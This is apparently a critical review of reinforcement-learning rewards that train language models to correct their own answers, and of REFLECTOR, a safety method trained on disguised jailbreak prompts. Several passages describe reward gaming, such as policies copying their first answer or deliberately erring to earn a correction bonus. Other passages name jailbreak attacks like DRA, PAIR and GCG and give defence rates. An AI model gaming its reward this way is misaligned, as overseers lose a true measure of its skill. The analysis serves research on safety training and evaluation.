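Most of the clear gains from normalising rewards separately come from tasks in which the rewards had different scales, such as tool calling. The main exception is Liu and colleagues' maths results, where both rewards are binary. Developers have good reason to normalise rewards separately when their scales differ widely, but the case is weaker when the rewards have similar spreads.

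GDPO has so far shown no benefit for safety. Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and GDPO's average scores on three test sets were equal to or slightly below those of GRPO with summed rewards. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-8B, described earlier, GDPO's safety error was also slightly higher than plain GRPO's.

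## Rewards for correcting a wrong answer

A reward for the final answer alone gives the same score to a policy that corrects its mistakes and one that avoids them, so training correction itself requires a separate reward. Most researchers who train it work on mathematics or programming, where a program can check the answer both before and after a reflection. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the pattern for later work in 2024 with SCoRe (self-correction via reinforcement learning). SCoRe uses REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, with a KL penalty. Later designs mostly use GRPO instead, and they differ in what earns the reward and which tokens receive it.

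### Five measures of self-correction

Kumar and colleagues use five measures to compare the model's first answer with its revised one. They started from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which before any further training had these values on 500 MATH problems:

| Measure | Definition | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | Share of problems right at the first attempt | 52.6% |
| Second-attempt accuracy | Share of problems right at the second attempt | 41.4% |
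| Change in accuracy | Second-attempt accuracy minus first-attempt accuracy | −11.2 points |
| Wrong-to-right rate | Share of problems wrong at first and right afterwards | 4.6% |
| Right-to-wrong rate | Share of problems right at first and wrong afterwards | 15.8% |

The change in accuracy equals the wrong-to-right rate minus the right-to-wrong rate, both measured as shares of all problems. Of its first answers, the model corrected about 10% of the wrong ones and made 30% of the right ones wrong.

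### Why fine-tuning on corrections fails

An obvious remedy is to collect successful corrections and fine-tune the model on them. Kumar and colleagues tried two versions. STaR, an existing method, has the model make two attempts and keeps the transcripts in which the second attempt repaired the first. They ran it for three rounds. Pair-SFT joins a wrong answer and a right answer to the same problem into an artificial correction. They also ran each method with extra examples in which both attempts were right:

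| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

STaR made the model spoil correct answers more often. All its examples begin with a wrong answer, so they never show the model when to leave an answer alone. The right-to-right examples reduced spoiling but also reduced repairs, and with Pair-SFT they eliminated both. The fine-tuned models often repeated their first answer unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse". One likely reason is that a corrected solution repeats much of the original text, so a model trained to predict each token can do well by copying.

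Fine-tuning can also teach a model to correct its earlier mistakes rather than its current ones. During Pair-SFT, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts that the original model had written, including attempts at problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own. Training had changed the kinds of mistakes it made, and the examples covered only the old kinds.

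### Why ordinary two-attempt training fails too

Reinforcement learning avoids the second problem because the policy practises on mistakes it has just made, but it does not prevent collapse. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded the policy for a correct second attempt, both attempts became more accurate but the gap between them did not grow. In most cases, the policy soon stopped changing its answer on the second attempt.

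They explain that this happens because two strategies can earn the same reward on the training problems. The policy can learn to improve its answer on the second attempt, or to give its best answer first and then repeat it. Only the first strategy helps on new problems where the first answer is wrong, but the reward doesn't favour it.

The untrained model's figures suggest that copying the first answer is also easier to learn than correcting it. If that model had copied all its first answers, its second-attempt accuracy would have been 52.6% instead of 41.4%. Copying therefore immediately raises accuracy by about 11 percentage points, whereas correcting an answer requires the policy to find its errors. Once the policy copies nearly every answer, few rollouts contain a correction that training could reinforce.

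### SCoRe's two stages

SCoRe first trains the policy to change its answers and then trains both attempts together. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 if the first and second attempts are correct and 0 otherwise. Stage I maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_2\big] - \beta_2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term here applies only to the first attempt and keeps it close to what the model would have written before this training. The policy therefore cannot raise $r_2$ by answering well on the first attempt and copying that answer on the second. On MATH, Kumar and colleagues set $\beta_2$ to 0.1, ten times the weight of the ordinary KL penalty.

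Stage II removes this restriction and rewards both attempts, with a bonus on the second:

$$R_1 = r_1, \qquad R_2 = r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

With $\alpha = 10$, the value they used, the rewards are:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 |

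$R_1$ trains only the tokens of the first attempt, and $R_2$ only those of the second. If the first attempt also received part of the bonus, the policy could earn more by getting the first attempt wrong and then correcting it. In a separate test, Kumar and colleagues gave the first attempt 80% of the later reward and set $\alpha$ to 1, but the policy still learned not to correct its answers.

Because each attempt is credited separately, the bonus on average makes a correct second attempt count 11 times as much as a correct first attempt, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a reward for progress. We can rewrite the second attempt's reward as $(1+\alpha)r_2 - \alpha r_1$. Since $r_1$ is fixed by the time the policy writes its second attempt, $\alpha r_1$ acts as a baseline and leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The bonus also makes the second attempt's reward larger relative to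 the KL penalty.

### What SCoRe achieved

On the 500 MATH problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. It corrected 29 wrong answers (5.8% of all problems) and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones (1.4%). The untrained model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points between attempts, so the trained model's change was 15.6 points better. Of this difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. However, the trained model had fewer wrong answers to correct, and it corrected 14.5% of them, up from about 10% before training.

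The evidence of repair was stronger in programming. Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on one set of short programming tasks, MBPP, and tested it on another, HumanEval. After training, accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second. The model corrected a wrong answer on 15.2% of tasks, up from 7.9% before training, and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 3.0%, down from 4.9%.

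They also removed parts of the method on MATH:

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | +4.4 |
| Training on single attempts only | 61.8% | 59.4% | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2% | 61.4% | +2.2 |
| No bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% | +2.6 |
| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2% | 58.4% | +2.2 |

The bonus accounts for 1.8 points of second-attempt accuracy, or nine problems, and Stage I for 3.0 points. Differences this small could easily shift with another training run. The version without the bonus still corrected itself to some extent, so Stage I seems to prevent much of the collapse on its own.

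The gain from correction looks smaller when SCoRe is compared with single-attempt training, which reached 61.8% with one answer. SCoRe's final accuracy was 2.6 points higher, but it needed two answers. However, writing the second answer seems to be a good use of computation. With 32 solutions per problem, taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing half as many solutions and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

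### Crediting only the reflection

Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, use GRPO and give credit to the reflection alone. The model attempts a task and a checking program tests the result. If the attempt fails, the model receives a message that it failed, writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and tries again with the explanation in view. Let $R_i$ be 1 if the retry after reflection $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The advantage of each token is then

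$$A_{i,t} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma} & \text{if token } t \text{ is part of the reflection} \\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A group consists of several reflections on the same failed attempt. The retry determines the reward, but training does not directly reinforce the retry's tokens. Bensal and colleagues chose this so that the model would learn to reflect in general, without specialising in the task. They write that they "do nothing" when the retry also fails. Under the GRPO formula, though, a reflection that leads to a failed retry gets a negative advantage whenever another reflection in its group leads to a successful one.

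To save computation, they trained only on tasks that the model had failed in earlier sampling. They tested function calling, another name for tool calling, and Countdown, where it must combine three or four given numbers to reach a target. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the models they trained, accuracy was:

| Task | Untrained, first try | Untrained, second try | Trained, first try | Trained, second try |
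|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling, four models | 52.9% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Countdown, six models | 14.6% | 19.4% | 26.9% | 35.5% |

Second-try accuracy rose by 9.0 points on function calling and by 16.0 on Countdown. Most of that gain came from better first tries, which improved by 7.8 and 12.3 points although no first-try tokens were rewarded. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to reflect improves reasoning generally. However, some reflections may work out the solution, so rewarding them would train the task directly. The one pair of reflections they show is some evidence against this, since the trained model's reflection is shorter and more general than the untrained model's.

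The share of failed first tries that the model then corrected also rose in all ten combinations of model and task. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, it rose from 4.5% to 15.5%. Some of these corrections would happen without any useful reflection, because a second try sometimes succeeds by chance.

These results come from an easier setting than SCoRe's. The model retries only answers already known to be wrong, so it never has to judge whether an answer is right and cannot turn a right answer into a wrong one. The paper also lacks a comparison with ordinary GRPO on the same tasks, so it shows that training on reflections works, but not that it works better than rewarding correct answers. Some models were too weak to benefit. The 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, for example, did not learn to correct itself on function calling.

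### Restarting from the mistake

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a reflection to guide a retry, but gives credit to the part of the retry that differs from the original attempt. The method is for mathematics and for agents, which are models that complete a task over several turns. The model reviews its attempt and names the turn where it first went wrong, then restarts from that turn with its own advice in the prompt. Half of each group is ordinary attempts and half is retries, so the method needs no more samples than GRPO.

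Shi and colleagues exclude the steps before the restart from the update, because these are identical in the original attempt and the retry and so cannot explain why one did better than the other. This avoids penalising good early steps for a later mistake, as trajectory-level credit does. Shi and colleagues also delete the advice before training on the retry, so that the policy learns to act well without it.

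Deleting the advice and the failed steps leaves a good start followed by a good continuation, with no error or recovery. The main objective therefore trains the policy to avoid the mistake. To keep the skill of reviewing and retrying, Shi and colleagues add SFT on reflections and retries that raised the reward. The whole system's relative improvements over other methods range from 5% to 52%. The system also triples the advantages of successful attempts, so this range does not show how much the selective credit contributes.

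### Training a second pass on the first pass's answers

In Multi-Layer GRPO, correction is a task of its own. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer GRPO*, first run ordinary GRPO on a group of answers. They then take each answer, add a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check that", and have the same policy write a group of $H$ continuations. With $R_{i,j}$ as the reward of continuation $j$ of answer $i$, the advantage is

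$$A_{i,j} = R_{i,j} - \frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} R_{i,k}$$

The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in a continuation receives that continuation's advantage, while the first answer's tokens receive only the advantage from the first pass. If the first answer was wrong and two of eight continuations correct it, those two get an advantage of +0.75 and the other six get −0.25. If the first answer was right, training discourages continuations that change it to a wrong one. When every continuation of a wrong answer is still wrong, the method discards the group, whose advantages would have been zero anyway.

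A bonus like SCoRe's is unnecessary here because all the continuations in a group start from the same answer. The bonus's $r_1$ term would be the same for every continuation, so it would cancel when the program subtracts the group's mean. That subtraction already compares continuations that repair the answer with those that fail to.

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested it on four sets of problems:

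| Test set | First pass after ordinary GRPO | Second pass, prompted only | Second pass, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.9% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| GSM8K | 83.4% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| Minerva Math | 35.1% | 36.1% | 39.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 39.9% | 45.5% | 50.4% |

Ding and colleagues emphasise a gain of 9.5 points over ordinary GRPO on MATH, but 6.6 of those points came from merely prompting the GRPO-trained model to check its work. Training the second pass added the other 2.9 points on MATH, and between 2.2 and 4.9 points across the four sets. These gains from training may be slightly too high, because the scoring rule they describe for the prompted pass gives only half credit in some cases.

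The full gain also doesn't come from a fair comparison with GRPO, because the second pass uses extra computation. A fairer test would give the GRPO model the same computation to write several answers and choose one by vote, as Kumar and colleagues did for SCoRe.

Ding and colleagues adopt SCoRe's wrong-to-right and right-to-wrong rates, but use them to compare the prompted second pass with the trained second pass, rather than the first answer with its correction. The 0.1% right-to-wrong rate they report on MATH therefore does not measure how often the policy changes a right first answer to a wrong one. They also argue that learning to correct improves first answers over time. Their table cannot support this, because its first-pass figures are the same as those of ordinary GRPO and do not measure first answers after the second-pass training.

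### Rewarding reflections that make a reference answer more likely

The designs described so far need a program that can check whether an answer is correct. *OPERA* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a reflection reward to creative writing, where no such program exists. Each training prompt comes with a reference response. As the policy reasons, OPERA measures the probability the policy assigns to that response and rewards reflections that raise that probability.

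The program splits the reasoning into steps and computes $\log P_j$, the log-probability of the reference response given the prompt and the first $j$ steps. A step counts as a productive reflection if it contains a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think" and if $\log P_j$ is higher than $\log P_{j-1}$. With $n$ productive reflections, the reflection reward is

$$R_{\text{self}} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau}\right), \qquad \tau = 2$$

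The hyperbolic tangent gives diminishing returns. One productive reflection earns 0.46, two earn 0.76, three earn 0.91 and four earn 0.96, so a policy gains little by adding more. The size of each increase in probability does not affect the reward, and a reflection that lowers the probability carries no penalty. A rollout can therefore lower the probability in one step and collect a reward for raising it again in the next.

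A second reward, $R_{\text{ppl}}$, compares whole rollouts. It is the share of the other rollouts in the group that make the reference response less probable than this one does. The total is

$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{ppl}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{self}}$$

GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to the whole rollout. The training data also includes maths problems, for which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. OPERA therefore does not test whether its reflection reward helps a model correct wrong answers in mathematics.

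Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, after SFT on 20,000 examples of reasoning with reflections. For Qwen3-8B, they also removed each reward in turn. The figures after the ± signs are the spreads they report:

| Version | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.70 ± 7.24 | 41.96 ± 11.39 | 71.92 ± 2.25 | 76.63 ± 0.57 |
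| Both rewards | 38.91 ± 6.58 | 49.79 ± 9.67 | 72.89 ± 1.75 | 78.19 ± 0.58 |
| No reflection reward | 38.92 ± 7.18 | 41.63 ± 10.68 | 71.29 ± 2.15 | 77.15 ± 0.57 |
| Reflection reward only | 33.69 ± 7.17 | 46.60 ± 12.80 | 68.56 ± 3.53 | 77.01 ± 0.52 |

Adding the reflection reward raised the score on three benchmarks and made no difference on one. The largest gain, 8.2 points, is smaller than the reported spread for that benchmark, and only the 1.0-point gain on WritingBench is clearly larger than its spread. With the reflection reward alone, the model scored lower on two benchmarks than it had after SFT. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a reward for the reasoning process must be paired with a reward for the outcome, which fits these figures. OPERA has no separate first attempt, so the results cannot show whether reflections repaired a bad draft.

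### Adding a reflection term to a maths reward

The simplest design adds a reflection score to the usual rewards. Wang (2026), in *GRPO and Reflection Reward for Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, uses the sum

$$R = w_1 R_{\text{accuracy}} + w_2 R_{\text{format}} + w_3 R_{\text{reflection}}$$

where $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are weights. The reflection term draws on four habits of good problem solving: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The paper gives neither the three weights nor a formula for the reflection term, so nobody can reproduce the reward from it. As written, the sum does not require a reflection to change anything or the final answer to be right. The whole rollout receives the credit.

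With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 58.6% to 73.8% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test like the one Kumar and colleagues used. Wang attributes 4.4 points to the reflection term, because a model trained with only accuracy and format rewards scored 69.4%. But the 69.4% comes from a separate project, Open R1, and the two runs may have differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled ablation.

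In a third run, Zeng, Huang and colleagues trained the same base model on 8,000 MATH problems with rule-based rewards and no reflection term. It reached 77.2%, higher than Wang's model trained with the reflection term. These results don't reliably show whether the reflection term raised or lowered accuracy, because the two teams got different scores even for the untrained model, 52.4% in Zeng and colleagues' evaluation and 58.6% in Wang's. This 6.2-point difference is larger than the gain that Wang attributes to reflection.

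Wang also notes that the reflection reward rose steadily during training, and more steeply for the larger model. The policy therefore learned to earn the reward, but Wang does not report accuracy before and after a reflection, so it is unclear whether the reflections corrected any wrong answers. When Wang applied the same GRPO stage to a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT, its MATH-500 score fell from 66.2% to 57.6%. Wang blames the drop on the small amount of GRPO data.

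Other designs reward a reflection only if it has the right effect. *SRPO* (2025), which trains models that handle images and text, rewards a reflection that corrects an error or preserves a right answer, and penalises one that does harm. It adds a reward that peaks at a target length, to discourage empty or wordy reflections. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and Li (2026) first fine-tune a model on the best critiques of its own output and then reward effective reflections. They report gains in accuracy and reflection quality on AIME 2024 and 2025.

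### The designs compared

A policy may get a higher final score only because it makes fewer mistakes on its first attempt, so first-attempt accuracy matters in this comparison. The table gives each design's gain over the closest version without its reflection term, where one exists.

| Design | Models | What earns the reward | Tokens that receive it | Gain from the reflection term | First-attempt accuracy reported |
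|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoRe (REINFORCE) | Gemini 1.5 Flash and 1.0 Pro | Each correct attempt, plus a bonus for improving on the first | Each attempt receives its own reward | 1.8 points on MATH from the bonus | Yes |
| Reflect, Retry, Reward | Qwen, Llama, Phi and Palmyra, 1.5B to 8B | A successful retry after a failure | The reflection only | No comparison with ordinary GRPO | Yes |
| Multi-Layer GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | A correct answer in each pass | Each pass receives its own reward | 2.2 to 4.9 points over a prompted second pass | Only before second-pass training |
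| OPERA | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | Reflections that make the reference response more likely, and the rollout's rank in its group | The whole rollout | 0 to 8.2 points on four writing benchmarks, mostly within the spread | No |
| Wang's reflection reward | Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | Accuracy, format and signs of reflection | The whole rollout | 4.4 points over another team's run | No |

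## The REFLECTOR design, which rewards safety and reflection together

REFLECTOR, which Ma and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), applies a reflection reward to safety, where a judge has to assess answers because there is no answer key. The policy receives one reward when its final answer is harmless, and gains or loses a smaller one if it reflected before its final answer. As in Wang's maths reward, the credit goes to the whole rollout, but REFLECTOR rewards reflection only when the final answer is harmless.

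### Fine-tuning on interrupted answers

Training starts with SFT on worked examples of reflection. To build these examples, Ma and colleagues produced 1,500 indirect jailbreaks with DRA, an existing attack that disguises a harmful request and leads the model to reconstruct it. The model to be trained answered each prompt, and a program cut off each answer after a random step. Some answers therefore stop near the start, and others only after most of the harmful content has appeared.

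GPT-5 acted as the teacher. It was instructed to play a student reviewing a faulty partial solution, and to write one sentence about the mistake in each step and a brief ethical alternative. In the training text, one special marker introduces the description of the mistakes and another introduces the alternatives. After these comes a continuation that declines the request and suggests something lawful. The trained model writes this continuation according to the main text, but the teacher writes it according to the appendix. A filter kept only examples that had the markers and ended safely.

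In one published example, the model starts outlining a plan for a cyberattack. It then writes that the plan is "highly unethical and illegal" and turns to security audits and other legal ways of protecting a network.

The training set also includes 500 ordinary instructions, rewritten with the same markers, to preserve general ability. Ma and colleagues found that this ratio of three safety examples to one general example was the best compromise. A higher share of safety data kept improving defence against openly harmful requests, but eventually lowered scores on general knowledge.

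Qi and colleagues' recovery examples go straight from a harmful opening to a refusal, whereas REFLECTOR's examples put a written review in between. The harmful opening is still part of the training text, and Ma and colleagues do not mention leaving its tokens out of the SFT loss. If they kept them in, this stage taught the model to begin harmful answers as well as to abandon them.

### The two rewards

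For reinforcement learning, the program uses only the prompts and their labels, and the policy writes its own answers in groups of eight. Each rollout gets the safety reward mentioned earlier, 1 for a harmless final answer and 0 for a harmful one, and a reflection reward:

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \begin{cases} +\lambda & \text{if the rollout reflects and ends harmlessly} \\ -\lambda & \text{if it reflects and ends in harm} \\ 0 & \text{if it does not reflect} \end{cases}$$

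An answer counts as harmless only if two judges accept it. One is the HarmBench classifier, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognise harmful answers. The other is GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which classifies answers as benign, refusals or harmful. Requiring both judges to accept an answer lets fewer harmful ones through, but a false alarm from either judge is enough to fail a good answer. With λ = 0.3, a false alarm lowers the reward for an immediate refusal by 1 point and for a recovery by 1.6, because the recovery's reflection reward also changes from +0.3 to −0.3.

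It is unclear whether both judges scored the main training runs. The appendix on reinforcement learning names only GPT-OSS-120B as the reward model and gives it a different set of labels: safe, unsafe and controversial.

That appendix also contains the judge's instructions, which require separate verdicts on the text before the first marker and on the final response. The program could therefore check whether a reflection had anything to correct. However, the published reward uses only the verdict on the final response. A rollout that refuses at once, reflects on its refusal and refuses again receives 1 + λ, the same as one that recovers from a harmful draft.

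### A group with four kinds of outcome

Ma and colleagues publish no advantages for individual rollouts. The groups below are invented examples, calculated from their formulas and not taken from their paper. They use λ = 0.3 for summed GRPO and a weight of 0.3 on the reflection advantage for GDPO, before its batch-wise step:

| Rollout | Number | Safety reward | Reflection reward | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
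|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses immediately | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.55 | +0.71 |
| Starts harmfully, reflects and recovers | 2 | 1 | +0.3 | +1.05 | +1.21 |
| Harmful, no reflection | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −1.35 |
| Harmful despite a reflection | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −1.58 | −1.85 |

For summed GRPO, the eight totals have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.61. An immediate refusal has a total of 1, so its advantage is 0.34/0.61, or +0.55.

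GDPO normalises the two rewards separately. Five of the eight answers are safe, so each safe answer gets a safety advantage of +0.77 and each harmful one gets −1.29. The normalised reflection rewards are +1.46 for a recovery, −0.21 for any rollout without a reflection and −1.88 for a reflection that ends in harm. The program multiplies the reflection values by 0.3 and adds them to the safety advantages.

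In this group, the safety reward determines the sign of the advantage under both methods, which is positive for every safe answer and negative for every harmful one. But both methods also give a recovery an advantage about 0.5 higher than that of an immediate refusal. Since every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, the harmful draft in a recovered answer receives +1.21 under GDPO, while the words of an immediate refusal receive +0.71.

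The choice between summed GRPO and GDPO makes little difference here. If the rest of the batch had the same spread as this group, the batch-wise step would divide GDPO's advantages by 1.20, giving +0.59, +1.01, −1.13 and −1.54, which are almost the same as summed GRPO's.

### When every answer is safe, or every answer is harmful

The two methods differ more in groups where the safety reward is equal for all eight answers. Suppose that four of them reflect and four do not:

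| Group | Rollout | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | Plain refusal | −1 | −0.3 |
| All safe | Reflects, then refuses | +1 | +0.3 |
| All harmful | No reflection | +1 | +0.3 |
| All harmful | Reflects | −1 | −0.3 |

In the all-safe group, summed GRPO pushes the policy away from plain refusals as hard as from wrong answers in an evenly split maths group. The value of λ makes no difference because the totals are 1 and 1 + λ, so dividing by their standard deviation, λ/2, cancels λ.

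In the all-harmful group, REFLECTOR's penalty makes the same arithmetic reinforce harmful answers that contain no reflection. This pushes the policy to stop reflecting on prompts it never answers safely. The gated reward that Liu and colleagues describe would give every harmful answer zero, leaving no difference to normalise.

GDPO reduces these advantages to ±0.3 because its weight applies after normalisation, but their signs stay the same. The reduction also depends on the rest of the batch, and it weakens as the policy becomes safer. Ma and colleagues give a batch size of 64, which would be eight groups of eight if they count rollouts. If one of those groups is the mixed one above and the other seven are all safe and half reflective, the batch-wise step changes the plain refusals' advantage from −0.3 to −0.59. If all eight groups are all safe and half reflective, it becomes −1, the same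 as under summed GRPO.

All-safe groups were probably common. After SFT, the Llama model defended against 88% of DRA prompts. If it did as well on the similar training prompts, at least 36% of its groups would have been all safe, and more if some prompts were easier than others. At the 92% it reached after reinforcement learning, at least 53% of groups would be all safe. Ma and colleagues also mixed in ordinary instructions at this stage, which nearly always get harmless answers. The published reflection formula makes no exception for harmless prompts, so rollouts on these would differ only in whether they reflected.

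### A reward for reflecting on easy prompts

In general, if a rollout that reflects ends safely with probability $q$, its expected reflection reward is $\lambda(2q-1)$, which is positive only when $q$ is above one half. The reward therefore encourages reflection on prompts that the policy usually handles safely and discourages it on prompts where the policy usually fails.

Suppose that reflecting on a hard prompt raises the chance of a safe ending from 5% to 10%. With λ = 0.3, the expected total reward is 0.05 without a reflection and −0.14 with one, so training discourages a reflection that helps. Now suppose that reflecting on an easy prompt lowers the chance of a safe ending from 95% to 90%. The expected total is 0.95 without a reflection and 1.14 with one, so training encourages a reflection that does harm. In a large group where half the rollouts reflect, GDPO with a weight of 0.3 also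 discourages reflection on the hard prompt and encourages it on the easy one.

The reward works as intended between these extremes, when reflecting turns a likely failure into a likely success. If reflecting raises the chance of a safe ending from 30% to 90%, the total reward is 0.30 without reflection and 1.14 with it. The design therefore depends heavily on how well reflection already works after SFT, before any reward is applied.

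### Where λ has an effect

Ma and colleagues write λ into the reflection reward itself. As shown earlier, GDPO cancels any constant inside a reward, so λ values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 would all produce the same advantages. Only λ = 0 would differ, because it removes the reflection reward.

The ablation nevertheless reports different results for the three values. If the program ran GDPO as described, the ablation must have varied the weight (0.3 in the appendix) on the normalised reflection advantage. The main text confusingly gives the formula for summed GRPO, in which λ does affect mixed groups.

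### Results against attacks

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured the defence success rate, the share of harmful prompts to which a model gives no harmful answer. They used four indirect attacks, including DRA, and three direct ones, which add text that weakens a model's refusal or reword the request until it works. They also used WildChat, a set of toxic requests from real conversations, and Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline. For Llama, averaged over the attacks in each category, the rates were:

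| Test | Untrained | Qi and colleagues' method | *STAIR* | REFLECTOR after SFT | REFLECTOR after GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct attacks | 85.5% | 88.8% | 91.5% | 93.1% | 96.8% |
| Four indirect attacks | 30.2% | 66.2% | 72.2% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| WildChat | 38.5% | 64.2% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 81.2% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 58.6% | 74.3% | 78.5% | 80.2% | 84.7% |

The strongest baseline, *STAIR* (2025), trains a model to reason about risks before it answers, using preferences between better and worse reasoning steps.

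On indirect attacks, which REFLECTOR was built to resist, SFT added 61.0 of the 64.4 points gained and reinforcement learning added 3.5. The Qwen model followed a similar pattern, rising from 28.5% to 87.5% with SFT and then to 92.1% with reinforcement learning. Most of this defence was therefore in place before the policy received any reward. Reinforcement learning contributed more on WildChat, where it added 8.8 points.

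Reinforcement learning also improved results on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions for which a grader scores how well the model avoids giving useful help. Without any attack, the score rose from 0.66 after SFT to 0.89. Under PAIR, the attack that keeps rewriting a prompt, it rose from 0.46 to 0.77.

The SFT model's low StrongREJECT scores seem inconsistent with its 90% defence success rate against PAIR on another set of prompts. The two tests use different questions and scoring rules, which may explain the gap. StrongREJECT's grader may also have counted the harmful drafts that the model wrote before reflecting. That would also explain why reinforcement learning helped so much, if it made those drafts rarer or shorter. Ma and colleagues do not report how harmful the drafts were.

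The defence also worked against attacks outside the training data. When Ma and colleagues rebuilt the SFT set from each of the four indirect attacks in turn, the defence success rate against DRA stayed between 90.6% and 92.3%. REFLECTOR raised the rate from 5% to 90% against a program that searches for new attack strategies, and from 21% to 91% in conversations that approach a harmful goal over several turns.

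The ordinary SFT and preference-training baselines used standard safety data, so they were not given comparable training on hidden requests. The experiments also lacked a baseline fine-tuned on the same 1,500 prompts with plain refusals in place of the reflections. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the REFLECTOR model learned to resist indirect attacks by reflecting or just learned to recognise them.

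### The comparison with STAIR

On StrongREJECT, Ma and colleagues give REFLECTOR 89.31% and *STAIR* 87.98%, but the two scores come from different tests. REFLECTOR's is for questions without any attack. *STAIR* reports 0.8798 as an average over two attacks, and a perfect score when there is no attack. Under the same conditions, the published scores for the Llama models are:

| StrongREJECT condition | *STAIR* | REFLECTOR |
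|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| PAIR attack | 0.792 | 0.767 |
| Persuasion attack | 0.968 | 0.933 |

*STAIR* is ahead in all three. The 40.54% Ma and colleagues list for the untrained model also matches *STAIR*'s average under attack, so the apparent rise from 40.54% to 89.31% overstates the gain. In the table's Qwen2.5-7B section, the *STAIR* score of 84.86% is the same as the one *STAIR* published for Qwen2-7B, an older model.

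The WildChat comparison may have the same problem. *STAIR* tested 219 prompts and REFLECTOR tested 500, yet both papers report exactly 69.86% for *STAIR*. The untrained model's scores differ, at 47.94% and 38.50%, as one would expect from different prompts.

REFLECTOR's lead on the four indirect attacks does not have this problem, since those results do not appear in *STAIR*. The lead averages 22 points, although REFLECTOR had trained on one of the four attacks.

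### The ablations

Ma and colleagues tested each training stage and several values of λ on the Llama model. They measured safety with WildChat, GCG (a direct attack) and DRA. They tested general knowledge with MMLU-Pro and language understanding with AdvGLUE, which uses text altered to mislead models.

| Version | WildChat | GCG | DRA | MMLU-Pro | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.50% | 78.40% | 10.04% | 44.25% | 58.33% |
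| SFT only | 72.40% | 90.96% | 88.16% | 45.14% | 59.62% |
| GDPO only | 76.80% | 89.61% | 87.88% | 44.56% | 54.20% |
| SFT and GDPO, λ = 0 | 72.40% | 84.62% | 83.65% | 45.14% | 59.62% |
| SFT and GDPO, λ = 0.3 | 81.20% | 94.23% | 92.31% | 45.20% | 68.29% |
| SFT and GDPO, λ = 0.5 | 79.40% | 92.30% | 91.73% | 44.02% | 63.41% |
| SFT and GDPO, λ = 0.8 | 77.00% | 91.34% | 92.11% | 42.15% | 60.03% |

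The λ = 0 row removes the reflection reward and keeps the safety reward, so it should be the key one. Taken at face value, it shows that the reflection reward adds 8.7 to 9.6 points on the safety tests. But its WildChat, MMLU-Pro and AdvGLUE scores match those for SFT alone to two decimal places. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, so a model trained further would be very unlikely to reproduce its old score exactly, let alone on three tests. And if this training had left the model unchanged, its GCG and DRA scores should have stayed the same, but they are 6.3 and 4.5 points lower.

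Some of these numbers are probably copies or mistakes. Until somebody repeats the run, the table cannot establish that the reflection reward improves safety.

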